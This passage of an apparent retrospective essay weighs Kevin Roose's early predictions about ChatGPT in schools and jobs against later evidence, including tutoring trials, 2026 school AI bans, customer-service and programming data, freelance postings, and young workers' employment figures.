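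This result bears directly on Roose's hope that ChatGPT could be an after-hours tutor. A tutor has to be correct, and it has to hold back answers that students should work out themselves. The plain chatbot got many of the problems wrong and also failed to hold back answers. The guarded tutor fixed both faults, so the trial doesn't show which mattered more. The trial supports the idea that a tutor of this kind needn't be worse than a textbook, but not that it is better.

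A trial at Harvard was more encouraging. Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught 194 physics students two lessons, one at home with an AI tutor and one in a class built around group problem-solving. Half the students started with the tutor and half with the class. The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI tutor, so students gained more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. But these were Harvard students tested right after the lesson, and their instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor to follow.

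Google and the education company Eedi reported a smaller trial in December 2025, with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked each message from an AI tutor before the student saw it, and approved about three-quarters with little or no editing. Students who had this help solved 66 percent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61 percent for those with human tutors alone. With so few students, that difference could easily be due to chance. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, a review of the research, found much as the Turkish trial did that general-purpose chatbots can improve students' work without improving what they learn, and that tools designed for teaching are more promising.

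Roose wrote that ChatGPT could be an effective teaching tool "with the right approach". That proved partly true. Carefully built tutors have helped in some trials, but he was recommending the plain chatbot, and students who use it at home usually have nobody to make sure they use it properly. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students with questions, but students can turn it off.

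Roose suggested that ChatGPT could explain Newton's laws "to a visual-spatial learner", but psychologists had already found little evidence that students learn more when teachers match lessons to a supposed learning style.

### The return of restrictions

In 2026 several school systems went back to restricting AI. In June, Norway announced that children aged 6 to 13 should generally not use it at school, and those aged 14 to 16 could use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision. According to Reuters' *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026), the prime minister feared that young children would skip important steps in learning to read, write and do mathematics.

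New York and Los Angeles followed on 2 September. New York's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, from preschool to eighth grade, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI on student devices in every grade. These policies are stricter than most. The Associated Press's *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (2026) counts at least 37 states with official guidance for schools writing AI policies.

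The new bans have a different purpose from those of 2023, which were meant to keep students away from a website that could do their homework. By 2026 schools had bought a lot of software with AI built in, and parents and teachers were campaigning to get it out of lessons. Roose's argument about phones and home computers doesn't apply to this software, because a school decides what software it gives students.

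New York may still struggle to carry out its school AI ban. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that the city was disabling AI features in 38 programs without saying which ones, and that officials had little data on how much AI its schools were using. Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) described turning off generative AI across a whole district as very difficult and maybe impossible.

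New York's policy for older students includes much of what Roose's side argued for. All high school students will get two 45-minute lessons a year on what AI is, its biases and its risks. Up to 50,000 of them can join pilot programs supervised by a trained teacher. One program, Edia, coaches students through math problems for at most 20 minutes a week and asks them to explain their reasoning. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, as Gold did.

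Roose never said how old students should be before they use a chatbot. His two main examples didn't involve young children, since Shields taught high school and Gold used ChatGPT himself to prepare a quiz. A ban through eighth grade therefore conflicts more with his headline than with his evidence.

Some teachers want tighter limits. Martina Meijer, who teaches fourth grade in New York, told Mills Rodrigo that the policy should include high school students because teenagers are vulnerable and may use chatbots as a kind of therapist. Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher, was pleased overall, but the coalition he belongs to objects to the pilots and to the lack of metrics for judging the tools.

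It is too early to say whether these bans protect learning. The Turkish trial gives some reason to think that keeping plain chatbots out of practice sessions could help, although it involved only teenagers and one subject. New York has promised a report on the moratorium's effects, but they will be hard to measure without good figures on how much children used AI before. It is also too early to judge Roose's claim that students will need hands-on experience. Children now in primary school won't graduate for years, and the particular skills Shields taught, such as how to word a request, may matter less as the programs improve.

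Roose wrote that opponents of ChatGPT were not irrational, and that writing the column had made him "a little sad", because he had loved school and didn't like to think of students asking a chatbot to do their work. A week later, though, he told a parent on the radio that nothing would make a child want to use ChatGPT more than a ban. But in Gould (2026), *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*, students complain that their teachers still use AI for slideshows and quizzes, and some want schools to be free of it altogether. At least one of these students belongs to the coalition that campaigned for the moratorium, so they may not be typical.

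## What he expected for jobs

In his Crooked Media interview of 16 December 2022, Roose told Brian Beutler that he had been wrong to expect AI to automate manual jobs before creative ones. He now saw that many "so-called creative jobs" involved a lot of repetition. A fashion designer might be a genius, he said, or might just be making variations on what Gucci did last spring.

Roose set out his earlier view in his 2021 book *Futureproof* and in interviews about it. He told Singularity University that work is hard for machines if it is surprising, social or scarce. Surprising work varies from day to day and has no fixed rules, so a program can't be trained on a million repetitions of it, as it can with chess. Social work makes people feel things. Scarce work involves high stakes or rare skills. On Fresh Air, he gave the example of emergency operators, saying that machines could already replace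 them but callers want a human. His publisher, Penguin Random House, says he urges readers towards creative work that "even the most advanced algorithms can't do".

He had never thought office workers were safe, though. Murphy noted that the book described bots taking over jobs in middle management, medicine and customer service, and Australian Book Review quoted its line that no job is inherently "robot-proof". So he still thought repetitive work was in danger, but had decided that creative work was more often repetitive than he had assumed.

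That explains only part of the reversal, because plenty of manual work is repetitive too. The rest is probably that manual work is harder to automate for lack of data and machinery. The internet has far more text and pictures for a model to learn from than material that would teach a robot to fix a pipe, and the robot also needs hardware that can do the repair.

So far the order looks roughly as Roose described it, at least for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) ranked American occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones, which include most manual jobs. But the more exposed group includes clerks and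 accountants as well as designers, so this is better evidence about desk work than about creative work.

### What it means to replace a worker

When people say AI will replace workers, they may mean that it will do some of a worker's tasks, make the worker faster, or make the job unnecessary. Roose switched between these meanings, as most people do.

Suppose a company has 100 support agents, and a new program lets each one resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. About 87 agents (100 divided by 1.15) could then handle the same number of problems. The company could lay off 13 people or not replace the next 13 who leave. It could also keep all 100 and handle 15 percent more problems, if customers have that many. So we can't predict how many jobs will be lost from a measured gain in speed alone.

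### Customer service

Roose told Beutler that companies would redesign "all of these customer service interactions" around language models, and that the result would be "much better" than the previous decade's chatbots.

The best-known field study tested an AI assistant that helped human agents at a large call centre, not a chatbot working alone. Agents who got the assistant became 15 percent more productive on average, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more problems an hour, while the most skilled got no faster and gave slightly worse answers. The company introduced the assistant in stages without randomly choosing who got it first, so the comparison is good but weaker than a randomised trial.

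Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further and let a chatbot answer customers directly. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the company's chats. Fortune (2025) later reported that Klarna was recruiting people again because relying on AI had led to "lower quality". Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him promising that there would always be a human for customers who wanted one.

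Klarna is a weaker example of AI failing than it first appears, because the company kept its chatbot. By early 2026, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. Klarna's figure measures how much work the chatbot does, not how well it does it.

Most companies have been more cautious. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20 percent had cut agents because of AI. More than half had kept staffing stable while handling more customers, like the company in the example that keeps all 100 agents. In a later survey, Gartner (2026) found that 31 percent had made AI-driven layoffs among frontline staff or planned to by early 2027. The two figures don't show whether cuts increased, because the later one includes planned layoffs. Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that blamed AI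 for job cuts will rehire for similar work by 2027.

Roose's forecast was partly right. Many companies rebuilt part of their customer service around language models. The new chatbots can handle far more kinds of questions than the limited airline bots he was complaining about, but Klarna's experience suggests that they still do worse than people on some of the work.

### Programming

Roose was more careful about programmers. In January 2023 a caller to WNYC said that Microsoft was laying off marketing staff but not coders, and asked what that implied. Roose answered that the programmers he had talked to weren't worried, because ChatGPT was just making them faster. He said companies still needed them "for now" to decide what to ask the chatbot and to check its output. But he rejected the idea that programmers would be the last to lose their jobs, and said they were "not immune".

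Most early experiments found that AI made programmers faster. In one that SIEPR describes, programmers with GitHub Copilot finished their tasks 56 percent faster, and in another the gains ranged from 10 to 30 percent depending on the firm. A Brookings review, *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, mentions an exception in which AI made developers slower. These studies tested older tools, most of which suggested code for a person to accept, while current agents can write whole programs.

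Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions the month before. Infobae, which reported the filing, wrote that the company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. That role is close to the job Roose said would remain. Anthropic sells Claude and has a strong incentive to use it heavily, so the figure is probably much higher than at a typical company.

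In the first version of their study, in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak, while older developers did much better. Across all ages, employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, but more slowly than before, according to SIEPR. Over the year to mid-2026, job postings for developers grew faster than postings for other occupations.

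All three parts of Roose's answer proved correct. He deserves particular credit for "not immune", because many people at the time recommended learning to code as protection from automation. He didn't foresee that beginners would have the most trouble. Early experiments found that AI helped beginners most, but this is compatible with their later trouble, because a tool that lets beginners work like experienced programmers may also reduce experienced programmers' need for their help.

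### Journalism, freelance writing and illustration

Beutler thought that judgement would protect good journalists, since a model couldn't tell which stories were worth pursuing. Roose disagreed. He said that much of what writers and analysts do is combine one argument with another, as the models do, and that on some days his own columns were "pretty predictable". Although he didn't think anyone was safe, he expected AI to replace opinion writers more easily than investigative reporters, who depend on human relationships and on getting people to divulge secrets.

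He wasn't ready to hand over his own column, though. He had tried Lex, a word processor with GPT-3 built in, when he was stuck on a paragraph. Scire quotes him as saying that the results were passable but not "unique or interesting or stylish" enough to use. He said GPT-4 might be better than he was, and then he would have to think hard about what he could "ethically and spiritually stand outsourcing". In the meantime, he imagined using AI to outline columns, do research and suggest counterarguments.

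The best evidence on opinion writing comes from Russell, Karpinska, Akinode and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran a detector on 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers and found that AI had written all or part of roughly 9 percent. They also found that opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI-written text as news articles in the same papers. Many of the flagged pieces were by prominent guests, not staff columnists. So AI is doing more opinion writing, as Roose expected, but this doesn't show that any columnist has lost a job to it.

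Freelancers are easier to study because clients post each job separately. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, compared postings on a large freelancing site before and after ChatGPT's release. Within about eight months, postings for writing and coding fell 21 percent relative to work such as video and audio editing, which the models of the time could not do. Postings for image creation fell 17 percent after image generators came out. Some clients may have moved elsewhere, but the timing and the types of jobs that declined fit well with AI as the cause.

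Illustrators say much the same. In an early 2024 survey of its members by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26 percent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work were probably more likely to answer. Roose had compared AI art to photography, which critics once called the death of art but which became its own genre. He also said that artists were right to be angry when a program trained on their pictures could copy their style. The comparison may hold for art as a whole, but illustrators can still lose work when their clients switch to image generators.

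Roose's ranking of opinion writers and investigative reporters was partly right. His other remark can't be scored because "anyone" is too broad and "safe" is too vague.

### The economy as a whole

Roose gave no figure for how many people would lose their jobs. In May 2025 he wrote in the Times that for some recent graduates the AI job apocalypse "may already be here". Economists still disagree about whether it is here.

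Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed data. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American companies, and followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment grew 10 percent in occupations less exposed to AI and fell 11 percent in the exposed ones. That left employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had also grown 10 percent. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. It came from slower hiring, not more departures, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

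The other main studies covered different things. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared new graduates by how exposed their college majors were to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported on an attempt to estimate how many white-collar jobs the economy would have had if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by researchers there and at the Yale Budget Lab, looked at whether workers were moving out of exposed occupations. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a government household survey to see whether graduates' unemployment had jumped in the summer of 2026.

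| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment at ages 22–25 in exposed occupations | 19 percent below the level it would have reached by keeping pace with less exposed occupations |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | First jobs of graduates with the most exposed majors | Employment down 5 percentage points, earnings down 13 percent |
| Irwin and Brown | White-collar jobs compared with the earlier trend | 1.5 million fewer |
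| Brookings | Share of workers in exposed occupations, 33 months after ChatGPT | Steady |
| SIEPR | Rise in unemployment since 2022 | 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations, 0.85 in the least exposed |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 | No significant rise |

The Yale lab has kept updating its figures, and it still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment in its October 2026 analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

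These results conflict less than they seem to. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed young workers removes at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample, which is very hard to see in a national total. The Brookings researchers conceded that their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one.

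Unemployment is also a poor measure of slow hiring, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a job in a shop counts as employed. Consistent with this, the Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying industries.

It is much less clear how much of the shortfall AI caused. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for that, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. After they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, the gap was 8 points, small enough that it could be due to chance. Something else may have hurt young graduates, or AI may hurt them because it is good at what college teaches, in which case the adjustment for graduates hides some of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national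 surveys.

Timing is the other difficulty. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, and research cited by Brookings shows that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall that year, before ChatGPT came out. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied that interest rates affect hiring in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. The gap has also kept growing long after rates peaked. SIEPR reasonably suggests that other causes probably explain the decline around 2022, and that AI becomes a more plausible cause from 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them.

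### Who gains

Beutler objected that workers who lose their jobs to machines don't get to keep the savings and make art instead. Roose agreed, but called this a political problem, not a technological one. During the Industrial Revolution, he said, some workers waited about 50 years for higher productivity to raise their wages. When American car factories automated in the mid-20th century, workers gained almost at once, mainly because their unions could bargain for a share. He said technology usually makes people better off in the long run, "but people don't live in the long run". He wanted systems to help those it displaced.

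By that reasoning, American workers are in a weak position, because only about a tenth of them belong to unions, down from about a third in the mid-1950s. But the post-war gains also came partly from a shortage of workers, which lasted for much of that period. In an essay that Irwin and Brown quote, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, similarly argues that governments should now aim for full employment because workers with several job offers can demand better pay.

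The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which labour's share is below half. But the share had been falling slowly for decades before ChatGPT, so AI can't be responsible for most of the decline.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) tried to isolate AI's part by comparing 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimated that real wage growth fell 6.7 percent after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable loss of jobs. The losses were largest among the lowest-paid workers and not measurable among the highest-paid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, with fewer young workers and little change in base pay. Edlich and Slok averaged over workers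 of all ages, so they could easily have missed a fall in hiring among the young, but that doesn't explain the disagreement about pay. They work for Apollo, an investment firm, and other economists should check their result before anyone relies on it.

Roose was explaining history more than making a forecast, and it is too early to say whether AI will follow the 19th-century pattern or the mid-20th-century one.

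### The two "maybes"

The December column's two "maybes", mass unemployment and "just a nifty tool", can each be compared with what has happened since, though they can't be scored as a forecast.

Mass unemployment has not happened. According to Irwin and Brown, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 jobs, or roughly 2 percent, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the fall.

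A test by the research group Epoch AI, published in November 2026, helps explain why so many office jobs survive. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. Even when a model scores 82 percent, someone still has to finish the work and notice the mistakes. But Epoch is one small organisation with demanding standards, and many employers would accept less.

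"Just a nifty tool" looks wrong too. Roose didn't list programmers among its users, yet their daily work has changed most. If AI is behind much of the fall in hiring among young workers, that is also a bigger effect than a nifty tool would have. The fall in hiring could matter more later, because people learn to do senior jobs by working in junior ones. EconoTimes reports that Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where future senior leaders would come from if the junior roles disappeared.
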